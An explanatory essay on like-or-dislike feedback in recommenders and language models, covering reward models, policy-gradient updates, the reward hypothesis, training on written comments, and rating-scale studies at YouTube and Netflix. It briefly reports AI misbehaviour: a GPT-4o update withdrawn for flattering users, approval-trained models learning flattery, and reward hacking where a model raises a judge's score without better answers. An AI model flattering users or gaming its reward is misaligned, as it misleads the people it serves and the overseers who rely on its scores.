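# Like-or-dislike feedback in learning systems: whether it is unavoidable and what can replace it

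## What a like or dislike tells a learning system

A recommender chooses or orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user separately. A language model produces text, and most people encounter one as a chat assistant. Companies often keep training both after release, partly on users' reactions to earlier outputs, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, a heart on a message, or a video watched to the end. An approval signal is a record, used for training or ranking, that a user liked, accepted or praised an output. Many approval signals are binary, meaning they have only two possible values, such as like and dislike or pressed and not pressed.

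A like or dislike takes a user one tap and costs a company almost nothing to store. It can also train a system to please people in ways that harm them, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. Does learning itself require the split into good and bad, or do designers choose it? What could a system learn from instead?

### Outputs, rewards and updates

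A recommender outputs an ordered list, and a language model outputs a passage of text. The policy is the rule that turns an input, such as a viewing history or a question, into an output. In current systems the policy is usually a trained model, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the user sees one answer drawn according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

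Training changes the adjustable values in small steps called updates, which can be guided by a loss or a reward. A loss measures how far a prediction was from the truth, and updates reduce it. A reward measures how good an output was, and updates make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The reward is usually a scalar, meaning a single number. Researchers disagree about whether one number can express every goal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis.

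Users judge only a small fraction of what a system produces, and training generates new outputs that no user has seen. Engineers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human judgments and score these outputs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at Meta, where the team built 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released each new version to users and used their conversations as data for the next one.

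### Kinds of feedback

Users give explicit feedback when a system asks them to judge something, while companies infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) counts star ratings, likes and thumbs as explicit, and clicks, viewing and purchases as implicit. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful but harder to interpret, because a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a user who ignored an item may never have seen it. Large recommenders use both. YouTube lists likes, dislikes, "Not interested" selections and satisfaction surveys among its main signals, along with watch and search history, and its homepage relies mostly on watch history.

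The line between explicit and implicit feedback is not sharp. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guidebook chapter for designers of AI products, points out that a public like is both a data point and a message to other people. Some users also click and watch on purpose to steer their feeds, which *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) gives as a reason to doubt that the two categories capture what people intend. Researchers also use the labels inconsistently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Meta chatbot on heart reactions and calls them implicit, although a user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart.

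Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and learns from rewards, also distinguishes between evaluative and instructive feedback. Suppose an assistant knows fifty dinners and suggests number 12. Evaluative feedback is a score for that dinner, say 7 out of 10. Instructive feedback is the dinner it should have suggested, say number 31. With only a score, the assistant still has to try other dinners to find out whether any are better. An instruction removes the need to search, and it would have been the same whatever the assistant had suggested.

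A like or dislike evaluates an answer, and so does a score out of ten. The score is a finer evaluation, but it still doesn't show what the answer should have been. The number of possible values is therefore a separate design choice from the kind of information collected.

### Four places where a two-way split can enter

Feedback can be split into two categories in the question the user sees, the label the database stores, the training objective, or the update that makes an output more or less likely. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for a quick dinner recipe. The assistant gives a good recipe, clear and well seasoned, but it takes two hours, and the user presses thumbs-down.

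When asked for feedback, the user had an opinion with two parts (good recipe, too slow), but the interface could record only one verdict. Other interfaces can record more, and Microsoft's design guidance for AI systems lists scales, short questionnaires and open text boxes as alternatives to thumbs. Some products have moved the other way, such as Netflix, which replaced its stars with thumbs in 2017. Google PAIR argues for thumbs on the grounds that the two answers exclude each other and cover the useful opinions, because "meh" gives a team little to act on. That is fair for a lukewarm user, but a user who found a recipe good and far too slow would also choose a rating near the middle of a five-star scale, and a team could easily act on that complaint.

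The database then keeps the conversation, the answer and a label, here 0 for disliked. A yes-or-no label doesn't have to come from a yes-or-no question. Nie and colleagues tried several signals, including whether a user had written a comment on a response, which leaves out what the comment said. Another was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, which gives a label without asking the user anything. Han and colleagues stored 1 for an answer with a heart and 0 for any answer without one. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so most zeros came from people who had pressed nothing. A user who rejected the two-hour recipe and one who cooked it happily and closed the app would both be recorded as 0.

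From labels like these, engineers commonly train a model to predict a probability. The standard loss for a yes-or-no label is

−[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)],

where s is the label, 1 or 0, and p is the predicted probability of a 1. Suppose the reward model had given the recipe a 0.8 chance of a thumbs-up. With s = 0 the loss is about 1.61, whereas a prediction of 0.3 would have cost 0.36, so the update lowers the prediction for this recipe and for answers like it. It does not drive the prediction to zero, because other users liked similar answers. If 70 out of 100 did, the loss over all hundred is smallest at p = 0.7.

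So two-valued labels can produce a finely graded score, but it measures what share of users approve, not how strongly they approve. An answer that 70 per cent of users find passable will outscore one that 60 per cent love.

Recommenders likewise build graded scores from many reactions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the social network X ranks posts in the code it released in 2025. For each post, the default ranking model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, adjusted by further multipliers. The released code sets all the weights to zero by default and X keeps the real ones elsewhere, so outsiders cannot tell which reactions X rewards. Weights that X published in 2023 counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. If a like has a weight of 1, a post with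 a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply would get 0.05 from the like and 0.27 from the reply. Each reaction either happens or does not, so the gradation comes from the predictions and the weights the company chose. X updated its published description in May 2026, and the newer system still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

The update to the policy comes last. One simple rule in reinforcement learning changes an output's internal score by

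α × (R − R̄) × (1 − π),

where R is the reward, R̄ the average reward so far, π the output's current probability and α a small step size. If the reward model now gives the two-hour recipe 0.6 and answers have averaged 0.7, the bracket is negative and the recipe becomes less likely. There is a two-way split here, but the thumbs did not cause it. A probability can only rise, fall or stay where it is, and a mark out of ten would end in the same choice of direction.

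A dislike also doesn't have to lower an answer's probability directly. Han and colleagues had the model write four candidate answers to each prompt and used a selected one for the update. The heart score was one of three objectives, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. At one stage of Meta's character training, Nie and colleagues generated several answers, kept only the highest-scoring one, and added it to the examples for the model to imitate if it passed a threshold. An answer like the slow recipe would become less likely at that stage only because the imitated answer became more likely and probabilities must sum to one. Other stages of the same training do lower answers' probabilities directly. Pressing a button may also cause no update at all. Google PAIR warns designers that a "show more" or "show less" control sometimes only filters the current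 content, while users believe they are training the model.

### What the click leaves out

A thumbs-down on a recipe applies to the whole answer, even if the user only objected to the two-hour cooking time. The user might have clicked the same button if the recipe were dull, expensive, or included an ingredient they can't eat. If the update makes the answer less likely, it can also make its clear steps and good seasoning less likely. Recommenders can similarly misidentify what feedback applies to. In an example from Google PAIR, a viewer wants more videos about parenthood, but the model records a preference for more videos by the same creator.

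The click also doesn't record how serious the fault was. A recipe that takes too long and a recipe that would make the user ill are both recorded as 0. In practice, updates do differ in size, but this depends on how rare each rating is. Suppose the labels are used directly as rewards in the rule above, and 80 per cent of ratings are likes. A like then moves the score in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a dislike in proportion to 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The dislike counts four times as much because dislikes are rarer, whether the complaint is trivial or grave.

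A dislike also depends on who pressed the button and when. A two-hour recipe is too long for this user on a working evening, but someone else, or the same user on a Sunday, might have been glad of it. A recommender that keeps a history for each user can capture some of that difference. A reward model that pools everyone's clicks, with no information about who pressed or when, can only average over it.

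The click also doesn't compare the answer with any alternative. The recipe may have been worse than a twenty-minute pasta but much better than nothing. A learner can treat a dislike of one answer as a vote for the other if there are exactly two possible answers and users are perfectly consistent, but not if their reactions vary. Suppose users like answer A 10 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent. Both fail at least 80 per cent of the time, so a learner that takes each dislike as evidence for the other answer keeps switching between them and never settles on B. To find the better answer, it has to track how often each one succeeds. A language model has vastly more than two possible answers, and a thumbs-down on one doesn't indicate which should replace it.

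Having many ratings makes up for some of this. The database stores the conversation along with the click, and the conversation contains the words "quick" and "two hours". Given enough similar exchanges, a reward model can learn that slow recipes get low ratings after requests for quick ones, even though no user ever gave that reason. This works only if the fault is detectable in the text and varies separately from other faults. If the slow recipes are also the long-winded ones, the model can't tell from the clicks alone which of the two people disliked. It also can't learn that a user disliked a recipe because they have no oven if they never mention it.

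The same user might have typed "something under thirty minutes, please". That sentence names the fault and describes a better answer, so it is partly instructive, and the user wrote it without being asked for feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses ordinary conversations as training data because they are abundant and contain implicit feedback, and because the field had lacked an effective method for learning from them. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce answers conditioned on the wording of the feedback, without having to convert it to a number. Engineers can later ask the model for the kind of answer that would draw a favourable comment.

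## Deciding whether the system needs approval at all

Every method below needs a way to separate better outputs from worse ones. Not all of them use a single number to do this, and researchers dispute whether one number can express every goal. The signal also doesn't have to be limited to two values or come from users' approval. A team that trains on likes may argue that it has no alternative, because a system can improve only if someone reports what was good, but that argument treats all three of these features as necessary.

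### Where up and down come from

The update rule in the recipe example, with its factor (R − R̄) × (1 − π), is a special case of the policy gradient, which works for any trainable policy. After each output, training changes the model's adjustable values by

α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(o | x),

where x is the input, o the output, R its reward, α the step size and b a baseline, usually the average reward. The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability, meaning the direction of change that raises this output's probability fastest. If R is above the baseline, the values move in that direction and the output becomes more likely. If R is below it, they move the opposite way. In a model with one score per output, the gradient for an output's own score is 1 − π, which gives the earlier rule.

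Suppose users rate five answers to the same question 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1 out of 5. The average is 3.4, so the factors (R − b) are +1.6, +0.6, +0.6, −0.4 and −2.4. The answer rated 3 becomes less likely, even though 3 is the middle of the scale and the user may have been content with it. If the other four ratings had been 1s and 2s, the answer rated 3 would have become more likely.

Likes work the same way, so a rare dislike counts for more than a common like. When 90 per cent of ratings are likes, a like counts as +0.1 and a dislike as −0.9. One dislike therefore cancels nine likes. An average answer gets nine likes for every dislike, so its probability doesn't change. An answer that 85 per cent of its users like averages 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 0.9 = −0.05 per rating, and the system becomes less likely to give it even though a large majority approved.

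The updates would still go in two directions without the baseline. All five ratings would be positive, so each answer would get a push upward whenever the model produced it. But probabilities sum to one, so raising one answer's probability lowers the others. Suppose the model produces each of the five answers once, with a probability of 0.2 each. Producing the answer rated 3 raises its score by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 (leaving out the step size). Producing the other four, whose ratings add up to 14, lowers it by 14 × 0.2 = 2.8. The net change is −0.4, the same as with the baseline. Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

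So the up-or-down direction comes from comparing outputs, whatever scale the user saw. Objectives designed for button presses, such as KTO, and for pairwise comparisons, such as the Bradley–Terry model, also make a comparison, though in different ways.

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training language models, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with a baseline, the group's average reward. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out that learning stalls when every answer in a group gets the same reward, whether all are liked or all are disliked, because each reward then equals the average.

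A more detailed reward can restore the missing differences. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) covers search agents, which look up information before they answer. In training, they receive a score for the final answer plus a bonus for progress in retrieving evidence. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and the bonus adds at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a fully wrong one. When all the attempts at a question fail, those that found more of the evidence still get a higher reward, so training can continue.

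### Whether one number can express a goal

The policy gradient uses a single number, R. In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that a single number is enough to express any goal. His reward hypothesis holds that having a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of that number received over time.

The reward hypothesis leaves open who supplies the reward, and it does not equate reward with pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports a discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas that distinguished the two. An athlete, for example, may endure pain in training for the reward of reaching a goal. A designer can likewise reward an assistant for pointing out a mistake that the user would rather not hear about. So even if the hypothesis is true, it gives no reason to use approval as the reward.

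In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough*, arguing that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that many tasks have several conflicting objectives. One of their examples was a kitchen robot from *Reward is Enough*, which might maximise its user's healthy eating, positive feedback or endorphin levels. A robot that serves cake every night could get positive feedback while making its user's diet less healthy.

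Silver and his co-authors had anticipated this and said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answered that a weighted sum can never select some good compromises. Suppose a designer scores recipes from 0 to 10 for taste and speed. A feast gets 10 and 0, instant noodles get 0 and 10, and a stir-fry gets 4 and 4. With a weight of w on taste and 1 − w on speed, the feast scores 10w, the noodles 10(1 − w) and the stir-fry always 4. Either the feast or the noodles scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the stir-fry, even though many people would want it on a weeknight.

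The designer could instead score each recipe by the lower of its two marks. The stir-fry would then win, even though this score is also a single number. The example is therefore a stronger argument against weighted sums, which X uses to rank posts, than against single-number scores in general.

Strict priorities are a harder case, as when a designer refuses to give up any safety for any gain in taste. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent such an ordering, which is true when both qualities vary continuously. But if a product has only a few safety grades and taste has a maximum, a large enough weight on safety produces the same ranking.

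Their argument about changing goals matters more in practice. A system that learns about each objective separately can adapt when priorities change, unlike one that has seen only the total. For example, a company that stores "well seasoned" and "too slow" as separate judgments can later put more weight on speed. If it stores only a combined score of 0.6, it has to ask people again.

Combining criteria can also erase the score differences that a system learns from. Suppose one answer is accurate but rude and another is polite but wrong. If each gets 1 for its strength and 0 for its weakness, an equal weighting gives both 0.5, and the system learns nothing from comparing them. More generally, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) proves that, under assumptions about how the criteria correlate, the combined score varies less from answer to answer than the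 score for any one category of criteria, unless the categories are perfectly correlated.

#### Rewards that ignore the past

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, the standard kind, which depends only on the current situation and action. The paper proves that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

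A simpler example is a meal planner that chooses pasta or rice for Monday and again for Tuesday. The designer wants variety, so pasta-rice and rice-pasta are both fine. A Markov reward gives points for each dinner without regard to the day before. Pasta-rice and rice-pasta together contain one pasta and one rice dinner on each day, and so do pasta-pasta and rice-rice, so the two pairs must earn the same total. If both varied plans tie for the best score, both repetitive plans must tie with them, and the reward can't single out variety.

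Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and nearly every setting they tried included some tasks that no Markov reward could express. One remedy is to make Monday's dinner part of Tuesday's situation, so that the reward can penalise repetition. Another is to use several numbers as the reward instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that these can always characterise a chosen set of policies, as long as each policy takes the same action whenever it is in the same situation. In the meal planner, one number could count pasta dinners and another rice dinners, with a requirement of at least one of each.

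Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable Markov reward whenever one exists, but it needs rewards that can take infinitely many values. When the reward can take only finitely many values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This result concerns rewards that a designer writes, not ratings that users give, but one would expect the opposite if learning needed two values.

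#### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between possible courses of events, including uncertain ones, and require it to meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** The preference covers every pair of options, if only by declaring a tie.
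- **Transitivity.** It does not run in a circle.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers curry to soup also prefers a coin toss between curry and salad to the same toss between soup and salad.
- **Continuity.** If soup ranks between curry and salad, there are odds at which a gamble on curry or salad is exactly as good as soup.
- **Temporal indifference.** Adding the same event before two courses of events multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on the event.

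The first four conditions, which are standard in economics, guarantee a suitable reward if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward also requires the fifth. The meal planner does not meet the fifth condition because Monday's dinner determines which dinner is better on Tuesday.

Goals with a limit on an average can break independence. Suppose a company wants the tastiest dinners it can offer with an average cooking time of at most 30 minutes. Curry scores 5 for taste and takes 30 minutes. A roast scores 9 but takes 40, so the company has to prefer the curry. Now suppose a coin toss each night decides between the main dish and a salad that scores 3 and takes 20 minutes. With curry, the averages are 4 for taste and 25 minutes. With the roast, they are 6 and 30 minutes, which is still within the limit, so the company now prefers the roast. "Be as helpful as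 possible while keeping harmful answers below one in a thousand" has the same structure, so the limits of the hypothesis apply to ordinary product goals.

Other goals fail because they involve values that someone refuses to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out such goals in advance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what is meant by goals and purposes. That seems right given Bowling and colleagues' result, which lets us ask about a particular goal instead of disputing the hypothesis in general.

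Approval usually comes from many people, and their combined preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent. Suppose one user ranks three recipes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows why no scalar reward can fit such a cycle. The differences in score from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero, but matching the majorities would require all three to be positive. If the users had instead given each recipe a thumbs up or down, each recipe would have a like rate. Like rates can always be ranked, so the data would not reveal the cycle.

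In practice, each update moves the model's adjustable values in one direction, so conflicting objectives have to be reconciled before the update. A designer can collect and store several separate judgments and wait until then to decide how to trade them off.

### Learning without a user's verdict

Language models learn a great deal before any user rates their answers. In next-token prediction, a model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a cookbook says "Bring the water to a boil" and the model gives "boil" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

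This training scores the model's predictions against the text itself, so no user has to approve of anything. It does not judge whether the recipes are good, so if the cookbook is terrible, the model learns to predict terrible recipes.

Imitation uses the same loss on examples that engineers have chosen because the answers are worth copying. Each update raises the log-probability of an answer given its question. This is like replacing (R − b) with 1 for every example in the policy-gradient formula, so no answer gets a negative weight.

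Whoever selects the examples now judges their quality. An expert can write the answers without asking users what they like. But a company that trains a model to imitate only the answers its users liked is still training on approval, even though the loss contains no reward. Meta's character training included a stage like this, which imitated only the highest-scoring answers.

For some tasks, a program can check the output. In the usual setup for coding problems, as Hübotter and colleagues describe it, the model writes a program, the training system runs it against tests, and the reward is often just pass or fail. Although this reward has only two values, it involves no approval, unlike a five-star rating. A pass-or-fail reward is the same for every failure, so *MulFeRL* (2026) adds written comments for attempts that a checker has rejected.

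A team deciding whether it needs approval can list what it wants from an output and ask who or what could judge each part. For a recipe, a program can add up the cooking times and check the ingredients against a list of allergies, and an editor can supply examples of clear instructions. But neither can determine whether the person who cooked the dinner enjoyed it. To learn that, the team has to ask users or infer it from what they do, and a like is one way of asking. Recommenders are harder to train without users' reactions than coding assistants are, because tests can check whether code works but not whether a film suits someone's evening.

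### Training on comments instead of scores

Written comments can combine praise and complaint, but the usual methods of reinforcement learning require someone to convert them into a number first. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues try to avoid this conversion. They point out that a correct but repetitive answer and a concise answer full of typos might both get 0.8, although the comments describe different problems. Scores also differ in meaning between tasks. Answers to easy mathematics questions get praise far more readily than answers to hard coding problems, which can bias a model trained on both.

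Their method, which they published in September 2025, is the feedback-conditional policy. An ordinary policy gives the probability of an answer for a question. This one gives the probability of an answer for a question and a comment together, in effect treating the comment as a description of the answer to write. Its target is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o),

where x is the question, o the answer and c the comment. The model before this training is π_ref, and p(c | x, o) is the chance that a commenter would write c about that answer. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the results rescaled to sum to one.

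Suppose a model has three possible answers to the request for a quick dinner. It gives a two-hour recipe with probability 0.6, a forty-minute curry with 0.3 and a twenty-minute pasta with 0.1. The chance that a user would comment "quick and clear" is 0.1 for the two-hour recipe, 0.4 for the curry and 0.9 for the pasta. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09, which sum to 0.27. Dividing each product by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.22, 0.44 and 0.33. The two-hour recipe drops from first to last. The curry now ranks above the pasta because the pasta's low starting probability outweighs its greater chance of earning the comment.

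#### The two training stages

A model cannot use this formula directly while writing, because a commenter reacts to a complete answer and the model produces one token at a time. Luo and colleagues instead train the model to approximate the result.

In the offline stage, the original model writes answers and a commenter responds to them. The researchers then put each comment, enclosed in special markers, before its question and train the model to predict the answer that received the comment. This is maximum likelihood training, as in imitation, with the comment as an extra input. The loss does not label any comment as good or bad, and bad answers are useful too. An answer that someone called incoherent becomes an example of what to write when the requested comment is "incoherent".

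The method relies on the model's existing language ability to combine what it has learned from different comments. Image generators can draw a banana surfing after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. Luo and colleagues hoped that a model trained on mixed comments, such as "correct but wordy" and "concise but wrong", could likewise produce a correct and concise answer when asked for one.

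In the online stage, the researchers put a favourable comment before each question and have the model write new answers. The commenter then responds to those answers, and the model trains on them with the new comments attached. If the commenter calls an answer written for "clear and correct" muddled, the answer goes into the training data with that comment, so the model can learn which of its attempts to earn praise fail.

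#### What the experiments found

Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, using mathematics and general reasoning questions. The feedback came from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, instead of people. For each answer, it wrote a casual comment in the style of a user and a more careful one in the style of a professional reviewer, and gave a scalar score.

Two of the alternatives were rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which imitates only correct answers, and GRPO, trained on GPT-5-nano's scores. The figures below are average accuracy in per cent, over five mathematics and three general reasoning benchmarks.

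| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| RFT | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

After the offline stage, the feedback-conditional policy was slightly behind RFT, which had the advantage of excluding wrong answers. After both stages, it was 0.3 points ahead of the best score-based result on each set of benchmarks. That margin is too small to show that comments work better than scores, and the ranking of the methods varied between benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GRPO scored 13.3 and the new method 7.5. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the new method led by 45.8 to 42.3. The results show that a model can learn about as much from comments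 as from scores by the same judge, at least for a model of this size and on questions with definite answers.

The model also learned what the comments meant. On one set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5 per cent right when the researchers asked for an answer that would receive a fully positive comment, and 17.1 per cent when they asked for one that would receive a fully negative comment. The original model got 63.8 per cent right. When the requested comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3 per cent of the answers contained code, compared with 22.7 per cent when the requested comment was fully positive.

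Comments in the style of ordinary users were slightly less useful than reviewer-style comments. In a comparison with a different training setup, average mathematics accuracy rose from 27.0 per cent to 32.8 per cent with user-style comments and to 35.3 per cent with reviewer-style ones. This is encouraging for products that already receive casual comments, although real users may be less consistent than GPT-5-nano's imitation of them.

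GRPO and the feedback-conditional policy reached similar accuracy within 30 online steps, but the judge, GPT-5-nano, went on to give GRPO's answers higher scores. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. The result fits that explanation, since GRPO's higher scores did not come with higher accuracy.

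### Where the judgment went

The paper describes the method as working without verifiers, scalar conversion or data filtering. That is accurate for the loss, which contains no verdict, but this version of the experiment used verdicts to select its data. To build the offline data, the researchers generated eight answers per question, discarded the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each of the rest. For the online stage, they used GPT-5-nano's scalar scores to assemble the pool of favourable comments.

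Someone also has to choose a comment each time the model is used. The drop to 17.1 per cent accuracy shows how much this choice affects the answers. The model has learned which answers go with which comments, but it has not learned to favour the answers that go with praise. A person, or a rule that a person wrote, makes that choice by requesting "accurate and clear" rather than "incoherent".

Luo and colleagues' own mathematics makes the connection to reward explicit. They prove that for a favourable comment c⁺, the ideal feedback-conditional policy is the one that maximises

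E[log p(c⁺ | x, o)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the policy's answers. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. The first part is an ordinary scalar reward, namely the log-probability that the answer would draw the favourable comment. The second is a penalty for changing too much, which is common in language-model training.

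In the dinner example, the rewards are ln 0.1 = −2.30 for the two-hour recipe, ln 0.4 = −0.92 for the curry and ln 0.9 = −0.11 for the pasta. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of −1.67 with no penalty. Always answering with the pasta gives a reward of −0.11 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −2.41. The highest possible total is −1.31, which comes from giving the recipe, curry and pasta probabilities of 0.22, 0.44 and 0.33, for an average reward of −0.95 and a penalty of 0.36.

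If a commenter always writes "correct" about right answers and never about wrong ones, the ideal policy gives right answers every time. A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones would produce the same policy. The method's procedure can do without scalar rewards, but a scalar reward could also have specified its ideal result, so the method doesn't refute the reward hypothesis.

The procedure still has an advantage over a conventional reward, which requires a company to decide what counts as good before training. Here the model learns from many kinds of comment, and the company or the user can choose among them afterwards. One person could request a recipe that would draw the comment "quick", and another could request one that would draw "worth the effort". The proof applies to each comment separately, so it describes a family of rewards, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of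 comment that appeared in training.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that use comments, place this kind of conditioning at one end of a spectrum because it keeps the whole comment. At the other end, training reduces the comment to a single number. Much of the later work uses both comments and numerical rewards. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) has a judge give a reward as well as comments, and *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to predict the comment while keeping the usual reward objective. *More Than a Score* (2026), which applies comments to a recommender, describes recent studies that combine written critiques with scalar rewards.

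Whether conditioning a model on comments avoids relying on approval depends on the comment requested. One of the favourable user-style comments in Luo and colleagues' experiment ends with the user saying they are satisfied with the result. Requesting that comment means requesting approval, and if users tend to express satisfaction when an answer flatters them, the model will learn to flatter. A comment such as "Takes under thirty minutes and lists every ingredient" describes the answer instead of the user's reaction, so conditioning on it is less likely to teach the model to please users.

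Descriptive comments can cause problems too. When Luo and colleagues included favourable comments about conciseness in the online stage, the model wrote shorter answers, received more comments praising their brevity, and trained on those comments. Its answers kept shrinking and training became unstable. The researchers had to remove comments about length from the pool, and the answers then grew steadily longer.

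## Choosing the buttons and allowing for people who press none

A company that decides it needs users' approval must choose how to ask for it. The usual options are a like button alone, like and dislike buttons, three levels (such as dislike, like and love), and five stars. A finer scale can record more about each opinion, but it takes longer to use and may discourage people from answering. On any scale, most users usually press nothing, and those who respond may differ from those who don't.

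### What each scale asks of users

Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, compared four scales in an online survey that 348 people completed. Participants rated films from memory and product reviews for helpfulness after reading them on the page. The times below are averages per item shown, and satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per review | Items rated (%) | Satisfaction |
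|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like button only | 3.12 | 13.59 | 39.4 | 2.78 |
| Thumbs up and down | 3.91 | 15.47 | 73.9 | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 69.5 | 4.17 |
| 100-point slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 67.9 | 2.56 |

Thumbs were only slightly faster than stars, a difference that could be due to chance, and people liked the stars better. The researchers also measured mental effort by timing how quickly participants clicked a button elsewhere on the page when it turned red. Only the like button clearly took less effort than the others.

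Ratings in the middle of the scale took longest. People needed about 2.5 seconds more to give a review three stars than to give it one. So lukewarm users spend the most time rating on a five-star scale, and they may be the most likely to skip rating where it is optional.

The like button collected far fewer ratings than the other scales because people had no way to record a dislike. Judging by those scales, participants could have rated about 70 per cent of the films. They pressed like for 39 per cent, so for roughly 31 per cent they probably had an opinion and chose not to press. The data don't distinguish those films from ones the participant had never seen.

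Participants earned points for rating quickly and consistently, so the survey is a poor guide to how many people will rate something without being asked. YouTube and Netflix provide better evidence, although both companies published only a few figures.

### YouTube's stars and Netflix's thumbs

In September 2009 YouTube published *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*, a blog post with a chart showing that the overwhelming majority of its videos had five-star ratings. The company concluded that people mainly rated videos they loved and ignored the others. InternetNews reported in *YouTube Gets a New, Less Cluttered Look* that 90 per cent of users in YouTube's tests picked five stars. According to Sparling and Sen, two, three and four stars together made up 5 per cent of YouTube's ratings. The site replaced the stars with like and dislike buttons at the end of March 2010, as Associated Press reported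 in *YouTube video playback pages get a new look* (2010).

YouTube lost little by removing the middle three stars, since people hardly used them. But its figures covered only people who had rated something. If viewers who found a video passable pressed nothing, the 90 per cent figure is a very poor guide to how viewers in general felt, and thumbs have the same problem.

YouTube also came close to removing the dislike button. In *Blame Me For YouTube's 'Dislike' Option*, Walk (2021) recalls that his team recommended removing it during the 2010 redesign, probably in part because dislikes distressed video creators. He overruled them and later decided he had been wrong. In 2021 YouTube hid the dislike count from the public but kept the button, and creators can still see the count for their own videos. Other companies can also collect dislikes without publishing them, though this doesn't show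 how much a dislike changes anyone's recommendations.

In 2016, Netflix tested thumbs up and thumbs down against its five-star ratings, and thumbs drew three times as many ratings. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) describes a test with hundreds of thousands of users, while *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away* (Liedtke, 2017) reports the same increase from a year of tests with millions of subscribers. Netflix switched to thumbs in April 2017.

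Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members had misunderstood the stars. On shopping sites a star rating contributes to a public average, so people thought of themselves as reviewers. Netflix used a member's ratings to personalise their suggestions, and the stars beside an unrated film were a prediction for that member. The labels may have added to the confusion. Liedtke lists the five meanings as "hated", "didn't like", "liked", "really liked" and "loved", so a viewer who gave three stars to a so-so film was reporting that they liked it.

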